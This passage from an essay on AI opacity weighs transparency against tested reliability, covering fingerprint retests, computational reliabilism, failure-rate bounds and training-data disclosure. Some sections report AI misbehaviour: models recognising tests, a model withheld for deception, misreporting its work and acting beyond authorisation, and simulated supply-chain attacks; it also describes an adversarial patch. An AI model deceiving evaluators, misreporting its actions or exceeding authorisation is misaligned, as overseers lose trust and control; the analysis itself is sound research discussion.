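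The neuroradiologist's training and record are evidence that she is reliable. A colleague can look for the plaques in the scan and judge whether they support her diagnosis, even if a hunch about the patient's age actually prompted it. She can therefore offer what Koskinen calls public justification without explaining how her brain reached the diagnosis. But the parallel with AI holds only if the software highlights something that other experts recognise as evidence. If it highlights a grey patch that means nothing to any neurologist, it shows which part of the scan influenced the model but gives no one a reason to accept the diagnosis.

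Koskinen's worry is most serious for data sets too large for anyone to check case by case. Suppose research assistants sort a million photographs using a written codebook. They may depart from it without realising, but the codebook states in advance what should count, and critics can object to it. A network that learned from labelled examples may have no such document. The researchers could still write one and have people check a random sample of the network's classifications against it. This would show how often the network departs from the stated criteria, and a careful team would supervise its assistants in the same way. The sample might still miss rare but serious errors, which the researchers would need to look for separately.

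Peters does not claim that reliability is enough. He says that scientists can trust the developers of an opaque model if the developers ensure that:

- the model is accurate;
- the relevant AI experts have verified and validated it;
- scientific experts have helped to design and update it;
- the developers monitor, control, optimise and constrain it so that it performs reliably;
- its after-the-fact explanations are understandable, plausible and consistent, and capture the model's processing faithfully and completely enough.

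The last condition requires some transparency, and Peters admits that existing methods may be far from meeting it. He leaves scientists and developers to decide how faithful an explanation must be, depending on what is at stake. One test of faithfulness is to mask the features that an explanation highlights and see whether the model's performance falls.

The faithfulness condition is hard to reconcile with Peters's own reductio. If experts can sincerely misreport their reasons and still deserve trust, it is not obvious why a model's explanations must be faithful for its developers to deserve trust. Peters could say that faithful explanations help where the record has gaps, just as a broker's reasons help her client predict what she will buy next. But that would make faithful explanations one useful source of evidence among several.

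*Of opaque oracles*, another reply to Koskinen, offers AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts protein structures, as a counterexample from scientific practice. The case is helpful because laboratories can determine a protein's structure by experiment and compare it with the prediction. Koskinen's demand that somebody defend the criteria has more force where no such comparison is possible, as with a contested social category.

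### What people have that machines lack

Even if the reductio succeeds against full transparency, there may be good reasons to ask more of AI than of people, one of which is that people can answer questions. A lawyer can ask an expert witness why she ruled out another explanation and what finding would have changed her mind. If the choice-blindness results apply here, her answers may not reveal what caused her judgement, but they still give the court arguments to test, or show that she has none. Questioning therefore supports a demand for justification, and for a chance to challenge it, more than a demand to see inside the system. Researchers can also question a classifier, in a sense, by giving it thousands of slightly altered cases, far more than a witness could be asked about.

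People also face sanctions. A negligent doctor can lose her licence, which gives her a reason to be careful. Zerilli and colleagues reply that humans need such incentives only because their motives can lead them astray, and that machines have no such motives. But developers can train a model on human ratings, and if raters prefer flattery to accuracy, training will push the model toward flattery. The companies that build AI also have commercial motives. Still, sanctions don't make a doctor's mind easier to read. They require someone to punish and enough evidence to establish what happened, so they are a reason to insist on liability and good records. Some of those records may concern a system's design, so sanctions are also a reason for partial disclosure.

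The difference most relevant to opacity is that experts share a background with the people who judge them. Anyone who has been tired or distracted knows roughly how a tired doctor goes wrong. People can also assume that a doctor who recognises pneumonia in hundreds of X-rays won't mistake the next one for an unrelated object because it has a sticker on it, but they can't assume this of an image classifier. Koskinen describes an experiment by Brown and colleagues, who designed a small, brightly coloured patch that made image classifiers label almost any scene containing it as a toaster. A person would have seen a jumble of colours beside the other objects in the scene.

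People can therefore infer less from an AI system's record of good performance than from a doctor's, because they have less idea which new cases resemble the old ones. Knowing which features the system uses would help, and so would testing it on deliberately strange cases, as the researchers did when they exposed the toaster problem. This is a good argument for some insight into AI systems, or for much more testing than human experts need, but not for full transparency. Familiarity can also make people too confident that they understand a human expert.

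Peters himself grants the last difference in his first reply to Koskinen, having developed the point in 2023. He says people can make their later conduct match the explanations they give, but current explanation software cannot do this for the model it describes. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience. If she then hires someone with even less, her colleagues will call her inconsistent. Knowing this, she has a reason to make experience count from now on, so her explanation can become true of her later decisions even if it was false when she gave it.

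There is some evidence that defending a choice one did not make can change later preferences. In follow-up studies of choice blindness, people who had defended a photograph they had not chosen tended to choose it when they saw the same pair again. Strandberg and colleagues asked people to rate a political statement and then misled some of them about which side they had taken. Many accepted the false answer and argued for it, and the change in attitude remained a week later, particularly among those who had given reasons.

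By comparison, a program might predict reoffending from a person's ethnicity while separate software attributes its predictions to age. Ethnicity and age may correlate closely enough for the explanation to look right. But giving that explanation does not make the program start using age, so the explanation remains false until a programmer notices the error.

This gives people a reason to expect an expert to follow a stated policy, but the applicant whom the recruiter rejected for some other reason still has a false explanation. Peters also notes that developers can regulate a model from outside by testing it and changing it when its behaviour doesn't match its explanations. If they do this well, users get much of the benefit without seeing inside the model. A language model is an intermediate case because a reason it has just given stays in its input and may influence the rest of the conversation,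 but by default not later ones.

### Experts who judge the same evidence twice

A similar reductio applies to the repeatability condition. If warranted trust required identical outputs for identical inputs, nobody could have good reason to trust an expert who sometimes changes her mind about the same evidence, as fingerprint examiners do at a measurable rate.

*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) reports a retest of 72 examiners about seven months after an earlier study. Each examiner received 25 pairs of prints they had already judged. Each pair contained a latent print (the kind a finger leaves at a crime scene) and a print taken from a known person. The examiner could decide that both came from the same finger, that they did not, or that the comparison was inconclusive.

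When examiners judged the same pairs of prints again, they repeated 89.1 per cent of their decisions that the prints matched and 90.1 per cent of their decisions that they did not. Most of the changed decisions became inconclusive, and examiners were less consistent on the pairs they had rated difficult. Because the verdicts changed, and not just their wording, the examiners fell short of semantic stability as well as bitwise determinism.

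The same examiners rarely made the most dangerous mistake, which is matching prints from different people. In the earlier study, the 169 participants did this in about 0.1 per cent of the relevant comparisons. They missed true matches much more often, in about 7.5 per cent. A court that knows these figures has good reason to give weight to a reported match, even if the examiner might not reach the same verdict every time. However, the figures come from a test, and casework may be different.

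A court might well trust a fingerprint examiner less after learning that her verdicts are inconsistent, and someone could insist that this undermines fingerprint evidence. Either response treats inconsistency as evidence of how reliable she is, and such evidence lowers trust by degrees. Under the repeatability condition, however, a single changed verdict would be enough to rule out trust.

Consistency would not have removed the mistakes either. The retest included four cases in which an examiner had wrongly declared a match, and none of the examiners repeated the error. If their decisions had been perfectly repeatable, they would have made all four mistakes again, and the retest would not have exposed them. Four cases are too few to support a general rate. Examiners did repeat 30 per cent of their wrong exclusions, so a repeated answer could still be wrong.

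A suspect may still object that the verdict depended on the day. If a fingerprint examiner declared a match in March but would have called the same comparison inconclusive in October, he has reason to complain, even if the average error rate is low. Making her repeat her March verdict would remove the variation without strengthening the evidence against him. He would be better served if a second examiner compared the prints without knowing the first one's answer, and if the court learned from the report that the prints were a borderline case.

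## Trust based on demonstrated reliability

Courts have good reason to give weight to fingerprint examiners because researchers have tested them and counted their mistakes. Computational reliabilism extends this idea to software. According to this theory, people are justified in believing an output if a reliable algorithm produced it, even if nobody can trace how. If the theory is right, it explains why the inductive evidence that Baron defended against Fan can be enough.

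### Computational reliabilism

The theory is based on process reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Someone who glances at a clock across the room is justified in believing that it is three o'clock because eyesight is usually accurate at that distance, even if she doesn't know how her retina works. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied the view to computer simulations, which run through too many steps for anyone to check.

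Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and contrasts it with justification by transparency. For a person S and an output o, his two definitions are roughly these:

- Transparency: S is justified in believing o just in case someone shows, directly or indirectly, the path through the algorithm that led to o, and S has reasons to believe that the algorithm took that path.
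- Computational reliabilism: S is justified in believing o if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm gives true outputs most of the time, and its makers must have specified, coded and maintained it using "reliability indicators".

"Most of the time" is too generous for many purposes, since a cancer test that was right in 51 cases out of 100 would pass. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, treat reliability as a matter of degree and relate it to a particular task and context, which leaves room for a stricter standard where mistakes cost more. Reliability is also more than a good record. Durán means a propensity, or what the algorithm would do over an appropriate range of cases, including cases it hasn't met yet. The record is evidence of that propensity, and so are the indicators, which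 he divides into three types:

- Technical performance covers accuracy and error rates, but also how the developers collected the data and validated the results.
- Computer-based scientific practice covers how well the algorithm implements accepted concepts and theories, and what expertise went into it.
- The social construction of reliability covers what happens when other people debate, test and try to replicate the outputs.

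Durán illustrates these with BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data for links between drugs and diseases. It proposed baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Favalli and colleagues objected that the drug might weaken the body's defences against other viruses, especially in immunodeficient patients. The team behind the proposal largely agreed, and research on the drug continued. The critics could make their case by discussing the drug rather than the code. But BenevolentAI isn't very opaque. It displays its findings as a graph, which showed the proteins baricitinib acts on, so the example doesn't establish how well the theory works for software that offers no such clues.

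Computational reliabilism also requires some disclosure, because nobody can judge whether a program implements accepted science without knowing something about its design. It does not require a step-by-step account of how each output arose.

Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, raise two difficulties with basing trust on demonstrated reliability. One missed cancer doesn't make a diagnostic system unreliable, but it could be disastrous for the patient, and doctors may need to re-examine the conditions in which they use the system. Evaluators are also unlikely to have every relevant indicator, so the few they have may count for too much, a problem Durán and Pozzi call "the tyranny of the few".

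### The network that sorted faces

In 2016, the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network to sort identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". About 1,120 of their roughly 1,850 photographs showed people with no convictions. The rest showed people who had convictions or were wanted by the police. The network's AUC was 0.954, which means it had about a 95 per cent chance of ranking a random photograph from the criminal group above a random one from the other group. Durán takes the score to mean that the network was right about 95 per cent of the time, but a network with that AUC could misclassify more than 5 per cent of the photographs, depending on where its users set the cut-off.

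To check that the network hadn't simply memorised its photographs, Wu and Zhang also retrained it with randomly assigned labels. Its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, about the level of chance, so the original network had apparently learned some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

Durán argues that the network was still unreliable because it had no connection to any established theory of the laws and the social and economic conditions that criminality depends on. This is hard to reconcile with his own definition of a reliable algorithm as one that gives true outputs most of the time. If the network did that, it was reliable whatever criminologists thought of it. Durán and Pozzi say that the network can be deemed reliable but that nobody should trust its outputs, because a judge who sentenced people based on the curve of their noses would violate their rights.

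Accuracy isn't reliability, because the score describes one collection of photographs, whereas reliability concerns everyone the network would be used on. About 39 per cent of the people in the collection were convicted or wanted. If the network flags 90 per cent of criminals and wrongly flags 10 per cent of everyone else, and the police use it on 10,000 people, 100 of them criminals, it will flag 90 criminals and 990 other people. Only one in twelve of the people it flags will be a criminal, although the network hasn't changed. Some of the wanted people in the collection may also have been innocent, so even a perfect score would show only that the network's labels matched official records.

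Durán also argues that transparency would not have helped, because it is circular to justify a network's outputs by citing the functions that produced them. This argument is weaker, because his example of Wu and Zhang looking inside the network is their appeal to its AUC, which anyone can calculate from the outputs and labels alone. The example therefore doesn't show what inspecting the network would reveal.

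An explanation can discredit an output as well as support it. Suppose a heatmap showed the network responding to shirt collars, because the people without convictions had mostly posed in smart clothes. Anyone who saw it would know that the score was no evidence about faces, let alone crime. This is only an illustration, since Wu and Zhang say they accounted for clothing. Durán's definition obscures the possibility that an explanation can discredit an output, because it treats showing the path as enough to justify belief, which few defenders of transparency would accept. He concedes part of the point in a footnote, where he allows that a defender of explainable AI could argue that the network ignored scientifically relevant features, and so have grounds for claims about justification.

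Researchers could find the same fault without a heatmap by photographing people in different shirts and checking whether the verdicts changed, but they would have to suspect the shirts first. Durán mentions a medical case in which the problem was just as hard to suspect. A model of pneumonia risk rated patients with asthma as low risk, and the pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had been treating those patients more intensively. A test on past patients would have counted the prediction as correct, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have sent home people who needed that extra care. Rich Caruana and colleagues, who reported the case, knew about the pattern because one of the models trained on the data consisted of rules people could read. Breaking down the results by group would also have revealed the pattern, as with the loan applicants, but people might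 not have thought to check patients with asthma without inspecting the rules.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors also rely on some treatments they cannot fully explain. In a 2019 article on black-box medical decisions, the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. They still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without being sure why it helps. Plausible explanations can also mislead. Doctors once gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, which they reasonably thought caused sudden deaths. They did so until a large trial found that two of the drugs made patients more likely to die. London concluded that where medical knowledge is incomplete, verifying that a system is accurate can matter more than explaining how it works.

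London's comparison is most convincing for AI systems that have undergone something like a drug trial. Such a trial measures whether patients do better, whereas many tests of diagnostic software measure only whether its answers match labels that doctors assigned earlier. Unlike a drug, which is the same chemical in every hospital, a network can also vary in accuracy with the make of the scanner. London gives a strong reason to reject explanation as a general requirement in medicine, but most AI systems would need better evidence than they now have for his argument to apply to them.

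Even excellent evidence that an AI system is reliable does not settle whether to act on its output. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) defends computational reliabilism for medical AI but describes justified belief in an output as "necessary but not sufficient" for justifying what a physician does. A reliable system might correctly predict that surgery gives a patient her best chance of living another five years, but she may still prefer fewer years without a long recovery in hospital. The doctor would be justified in believing the prediction but wrong to operate against her wishes.

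Another difficulty arises when the doctor and the system disagree about the diagnosis itself. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that a rule of deferring to whichever is more reliable can give different answers depending on how narrowly patients are grouped. For example, the system may be more accurate over all patients and the doctor more accurate with young ones. A patient who is young, diabetic and pregnant belongs to several groups at once, and narrower groups have fewer test cases.

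### What a clean record establishes

A small number of test cases limits what even a perfect score can show. Let $p$ be the probability that a system fails on any one trial, and suppose that the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through $n$ trials without a failure is

$$(1-p)^n$$

The 95 per cent upper limit on $p$ is the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

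$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about three per thousand. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't show this. If people used the system a million times a day, the clean record would be compatible with up to 3,000 failures a day. To bring the limit down to one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure. A single failure would raise that to about 4.7 million, and if the developers changed the system to fix the fault, the testers would have to start the count again.

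These figures assume independent trials. If a benchmark consists of 50 questions, each reworded 20 times, and the system always treats rewordings of the same question alike, the testers have only 50 independent trials. The upper limit is then about 6 per cent, not 0.3 per cent.

### Systems that must almost never fail

For some systems, no feasible number of trials is enough to show that they are sufficiently reliable. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) make this case in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, drawing on the engineering of aircraft and other critical systems. They use the rule of thumb that a system that has run for n hours without failing has about an even chance of running for another n hours without failing, if nobody knows anything else about it. Commercial aircraft must suffer no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Supporting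 that rate by testing alone would take about a billion hours, or around 115,000 years. Even with 1,000 copies running at once, it would take more than a century.

Regulators can certify aircraft because they have evidence besides testing. Engineers design the critical software so that people can understand it, then examine the design and code for faults. If this leaves them 95 per cent confident that there are none, then according to Bloomfield and Rushby, n hours without a failure make it likely that the system will run for another 10n hours without one. If a new type of aircraft will fly 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing are therefore enough to support that year, and a first year without failures then supports a second.

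With neural networks, engineers can't get this head start. Training determines how a network behaves, and nobody can examine the trained network well enough to be confident it has no faults. This is a better argument for transparency than von Eschenbach's, because it identifies a level of risk beyond which behavioural evidence is not enough and explains what understanding the system would add.

However, the argument applies only to systems that must be extremely reliable. Bloomfield and Rushby allow that testing might be enough to support a failure rate of about one in a thousand. Even that would be hard, because the testers would have to draw their cases at random from real use and judge every result correctly. Self-driving cars fall between these two levels of reliability. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a target of one death per billion miles, about a tenth of the present American rate,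 though they think the public may insist on better. By the 3/n rule, supporting that target takes three billion miles without a death. A fleet of 10,000 cars driving day and night at 30 miles an hour would cover the distance in a little over a year. But this would expose other road users to unproven cars, and the makers could not change the software until the test ended.

Bloomfield and Rushby leave open the possibility of trusting a critical system that contains a neural network. They recommend guarding the network with simpler components that engineers can understand. For example, if a network proposes doses for patients, a conventional program could block any dose above a safe maximum. People could then be very confident that no patient would receive more than the maximum, while assuming very little about the network. This is harder for a self-driving car, because a guard that stops the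 car from hitting pedestrians has to recognise them, which usually takes another network.

### New conditions and new versions

Durán uses Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, as an example of a track record that did not carry over to new places. The system reportedly did well in the United States, although Durán adds that many of IBM's claims were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best diagnosis. This disagreement doesn't prove that the system was wrong, since local doctors can be mistaken too, but its American record couldn't settle who was right.

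The system can also change while its surroundings stay the same. A company may retrain a model or replace it with another under the same name. Strictly speaking, the track record then starts again from zero, unless there is good reason to think the update did not change the tested behaviour. A hospital that chose a system because of its track record would need to know about the update, so even people who rely entirely on behaviour are entitled to some disclosure.

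Ferrario and colleagues build such precautions into computational reliabilism. Their indicators include tests under the intended conditions of use, stress tests for foreseeable changes, monitoring after release, and records of each version. Most of these require continuing work, often with the help of outside audits.

### Models that recognise tests

Language models can also undermine the comparison between tests and use, because many can pick up signs that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models it examined, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. It scored above 0.7 on the measure Wu and Zhang used, where guessing would score 0.5. The models therefore carry information about whether a prompt is a test, but this result alone does not show that they act on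 it.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment, the degree to which its behaviour follows human intentions. The model had referred to being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. Larger models may be more prone to recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), which examines small models, finds that signs of test recognition increase markedly as size approaches 12 billion parameters. It reports that editing prompts and adjusting the models' internal activity produced an average "behavioral flip rate" of 70.58 per cent. This was measured on 200 prompts that strongly triggered recognition, so it is not an estimate for ordinary use.

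If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, repeating the test more times won't show how it behaves in real use. Three million passes would only give a very precise estimate of its behaviour under test. Evaluators can try to make tests indistinguishable from real use, or they can monitor real use. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, can provide further evidence. The six-model result already depended on access to the models' internal activity, so people who want to rely on behavioural tests have a reason to give at least some evaluators that access.

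### OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because of how it had behaved in internal tests. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model showed more deception than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. The Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it told users about its work.

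All of these reasons concern what the model did, so OpenAI didn't need to know how the weights produced the behaviour to justify withholding trust. Tests are much better at justifying distrust than at establishing trust, since a few dozen failures can show that a model fails too often, while no feasible number of passes can show that it fails less than once in a billion uses. Test recognition probably doesn't weaken the case for withholding the model either, because if it affected the results, it would likely have made the model look safer than it was. It would be a greater worry if OpenAI retrained the model and it then passed the same tests, because the training might have taught it to handle those tests and little else.

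The results also depend on who chooses the tests. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, the related model it did release, stays within its authorised scope better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. These attacks tamper with software that other people will install. Both findings could be correct, because the tests cover different situations and the Institute may not have used every safeguard that customers get. A company that plans to let the model work on its software should probably give more weight to the Institute's result, because the Institute's tests are closer to the intended use and it doesn't sell the model.

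## What disclosing training data and weights reveals

A high test score is weak evidence of skill if the test was in the model's training data. A model trained on the questions and answers of a medical exam might pass from memory and still do badly with new patients, and nobody could tell this from the score. So even people who base their trust entirely on test results have a reason to ask what data a model was trained on.

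### What each ingredient shows

If a developer discloses its training data, outsiders can search it for the questions used to test the model, which is the most direct way to check whether the model could have memorised them. Finding the questions discredits the test score, but finding none is less conclusive, because a search for exact wording misses translations and paraphrases. Without the data, outsiders can still check for memorisation by writing new questions of the same difficulty and seeing whether the score falls. Disclosure also lets a novelist check whether her book is in the data, and lets researchers count how much of the text is in Swahili. But the data doesn't show what the model learned from it. A model trained on a thousand pages of vaccine misinformation may repeat it, or may have become good at recognising it.

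The training code and recipe show what the developers did with the data. If a company claims to have removed personal information, an outsider can read the filter, run it on sample pages and see what it misses. But the code can't show whether the company ran that filter on the real data.

Outsiders who have a model's weights can run it themselves and test it as often as they like, including on cases its maker would rather avoid. They can also keep their copy, so a hospital's model stays the same until the hospital changes it, even if the supplier releases a different model under the same name. Researchers can study the model's internal activity, although billions of numbers are difficult to interpret. But outsiders can learn little from the weights about how they were produced, and customers who use the company's hosted service can't be sure that it runs the published version.

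Post-training data, the ratings and exercises that shape a model's replies, shows what the company rewarded. If the company told raters to prefer agreeable answers, outsiders know to test for flattery. Raters who were told to prefer honest answers may in practice reward ones that sound confident, so the ratings are more informative than the instructions. Neither shows how far the model generalised from this training.

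The system prompt, the company's standing instructions to the model, is the easiest part of an AI system to read. If an investment assistant's prompt tells it to recommend its owner's funds, customers who read the prompt can see whose interests the assistant serves without knowing any machine learning. A prompt with no such instruction is less informative, because the model may have learned the same preference in training and the company can change the prompt at any time.

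### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores the companies that build large general-purpose models on how much they make public. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), assessed 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources that go into a model, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents. Two researchers independently scored every indicator and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time. The companies could then contest their scores.

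The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the history of the Index, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies scored worst on disclosing the properties of their training data, such as its size and mix of languages. They earned 15 per cent of those points on average, and eight of the 13 earned none. Five companies released their weights, but only IBM released code that lets outsiders train and run the model. Stanford's 2026 AI Index similarly found that most models come without their training code, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026).

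Twelve of the 13 companies published test results for their models' capabilities, but none adequately disclosed how far the tests overlapped with the training data. Outsiders therefore can't rule out, even for IBM, that a model scored well because it had memorised the answers during training. Only IBM and AI21 Labs published the code and prompts that would let others repeat the capability tests.

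The average had been 58 in 2024, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated. They are probably right, but the size of the fall is misleading because they replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, made others stricter and left only nine unchanged. They also scored a different set of companies, fewer of which submitted reports. Better evidence comes from companies that stopped disclosing something they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, for example, revealed in 2024 how much computation it used to train its model, but didn't in 2025.

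A company's total score also combines very different disclosures, and publishing an organisation chart counts as much as revealing the size of the training data. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release their models' weights, which most companies don't, but their scores average only 30. A few of the individual indicators are more useful than the total for deciding whether to trust a model for a particular purpose.

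### The European summary of training content

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the summary should help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights. The duty took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026. CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data* gives a deadline of August 2027 for models already on the market.

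Providers have to fill in a template that summarises their training data. They must list the types and sizes of data, the public and private datasets, and any user data or synthetic data, which is text that other models wrote. According to PYMNTS, they must also list the top 10 per cent of the internet domains they collected data from, ranked by how much they took from each. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* welcomes the summary's coverage of every stage from initial training to post-training, but complains that providers can give sizes in broad ranges.

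Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found only five training data summaries to assess by March, none of them from a leading company. By August, AI Accountability Lab had found 39, according to its report *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), but its researchers had trouble finding them and thought another 20 were missing. Most of those they graded got a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. OpenAI says it publishes summaries to comply with the Act, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). AI Accountability Lab found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, though it noted that Sol might not need its own if it is based on Luna.

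The information that providers left out matters more than the grades they received. No provider said which websites it had crawled, even though the template includes that question. Most named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not the edition they used. If they had named the edition, a newspaper could check whether it contained its articles, and an exam writer could check for the exam's questions. The provider might have filtered those pages out before training, but finding them in the archive would give the exam writer a reason to ask.

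Even a perfect summary would not show whether a model had memorised the exam, because it describes sources, not individual documents. Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* points out that the AI Office will check whether providers have filled in the template correctly, but not whether they used any specific work. The office has started to press for better answers, sending formal requests in late August to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries nor taken part in informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

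California also requires high-level summaries of training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) says that policymakers want such disclosures to work like nutrition labels. Food labels are useful because scientists know how salt affects people, whereas nobody can yet predict a model's behavior from a list of datasets. The summaries are more useful for settling who has a claim against the company than for deciding whether to believe the model's answers.

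### Open weights and rebuildable models

People often call a model open source when its maker has published only the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition.

A few developers publish much more. The Allen Institute for AI released OLMo 3 in November 2025 with its weights, code, training and post-training data, and copies of the model saved at different stages of training. A Swiss public consortium released the weights, data and training code of its model, Apertus. Blankvoort and colleagues gave Apertus's training summary straight A's. Anyone with the time and the computers can search the training data of models like these for exam questions.

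Outsiders still have to trust that the published data produced the published weights. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) compares this with a problem that programmers have largely solved for ordinary software. People can read a program's source code, but they run a file that a computer has built from it, and an attacker who controls that computer can add code that isn't in the source. Some projects therefore ensure that anyone who builds the program from the same source with the same tools gets exactly the same file. If the files differ by even a single bit, something went wrong or somebody tampered with the build.

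Language models are much harder to rebuild. Hatta notes that the result depends on the settings, the random numbers the training software drew, the versions of every program involved and the hardware, as well as the code and data. Knowing the random generator's starting number isn't enough, because the way a large cluster divides up its work affects which random numbers go where. In the top tier of the Linux Foundation's scheme for grading openness, developers publish all 17 components of a model, but Hatta notes that this still doesn't guarantee identical weights. The Open Source Initiative asks only for enough information for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system.

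Hatta proposes seven requirements for a model that others can rebuild:

1. Developers list every input, including the exact training data.
2. They make training deterministic, or state how large a numerical difference they allow and how they will test for it.
3. They disclose the hardware and software that the result depends on.
4. Third parties rebuild or rerun models and publish the results.
5. A system that modifies itself keeps a signed log of every change.
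6. Each modified version of such a system can itself be rebuilt.
7. The whole scheme is affordable.

He admits that nobody knows how to guarantee the sixth. The seventh rules out most of the models people use, since he thinks demanding a full rebuild of a model with a trillion weights makes no sense at 2026 prices. He would start with small models and let outsiders rebuild samples of the training. Chen and colleagues showed in 2022 that smaller models can be rebuilt, exactly reproducing six open-source deep-learning models and one commercial one.

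A successful rebuild would show that the weights came from the stated training inputs, but not that those inputs were good. If an attacker had planted false pages in the web data, everyone who rebuilt the model would reproduce the resulting flaws. Users can also test what the model does, so Hatta goes too far when he says that, because no user can read a trillion numbers, checking the procedure is the only available form of audit.

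If a second team follows the recipe and gets a model with a similar error rate, it has replicated a finding in Gundersen's sense, and there is more reason to think the recipe works. But an approximate rebuild like this doesn't show whether somebody tampered with the first model.

### The case for disclosure and the reasons against it

The best argument for disclosure starts from the claim in Cofone's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, published in June 2026, that the people who choose opacity often benefit from it. His main example is nH Predict, a tool that the insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. Managers set staff a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the predictions. A US Senate investigation found that the rate at which the insurer refused such care more than doubled after it introduced the tool.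 The company resisted disclosing how the tool worked for years, until a federal court ordered it in March 2026 to hand over internal documents.

According to the lawsuit, patients who appealed won about nine times in ten, but fewer than one in 500 appealed. Cofone infers that the system was making errors at scale. The figures don't quite establish this, because patients with the strongest cases may have been the most likely to appeal, and we don't know how many of the other refusals were wrong. Still, losing nine appeals in ten calls for an explanation, and regulators who had seen the figures could have checked a random sample of the refusals that patients didn't appeal.

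Cofone also answers two common defences of secrecy. The first is that people who know the criteria will game the system. He replies that this is a danger only if they can easily change what the system measures and don't really improve by doing so. For example, someone who raises her credit score by paying her bills on time for five years has become a better borrower. The second defence is trade secrecy, which he accepts for many consumer products but finds much weaker when a system affects people's credit, employment or insurance. He doesn't think "it's proprietary" is an adequate answer to a question about error rates.

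The scores in the Index support his view that much opacity is chosen. IBM earned every point for disclosing the resources behind its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. The training summaries from small research teams also suggest that a large company has the resources to write a good one. Some companies might not be able to disclose as much as IBM at the same cost, but this evidence makes it hard to believe that disclosure is impossible.

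Full publication has drawbacks, though. Training data can contain names, addresses and medical details from web pages, and publishing it would spread them further. Hatta adds that developers often have no legal right to redistribute the copyrighted text they collected. Releasing weights creates a security problem, because a company can't recall them and anyone with a copy can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A company may also have spent a great deal on a training recipe that rivals would copy within weeks. Wan and colleagues mention that copyright cases discourage companies from describing their data. Fear of lawsuits is a less respectable reason for secrecy, because if a company did use people's work unlawfully, those people have a strong claim to find out.

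Most of these drawbacks come from publishing everything to everyone. A developer could let exam writers submit their questions and learn whether they appear in the training data, without releasing any of the data, and an auditor could confirm in confidence that the developer had searched honestly. Cofone himself argues for graduated disclosure, in which the public gets outcomes and error rates while auditors and regulators get more sensitive material. In the UnitedHealth case, the most useful figures were refusals, appeals and reversals, which people could understand without the tool's code. His argument is a strong one against secrecy, but it doesn't support the transparency condition.

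### Traits that inspection can miss

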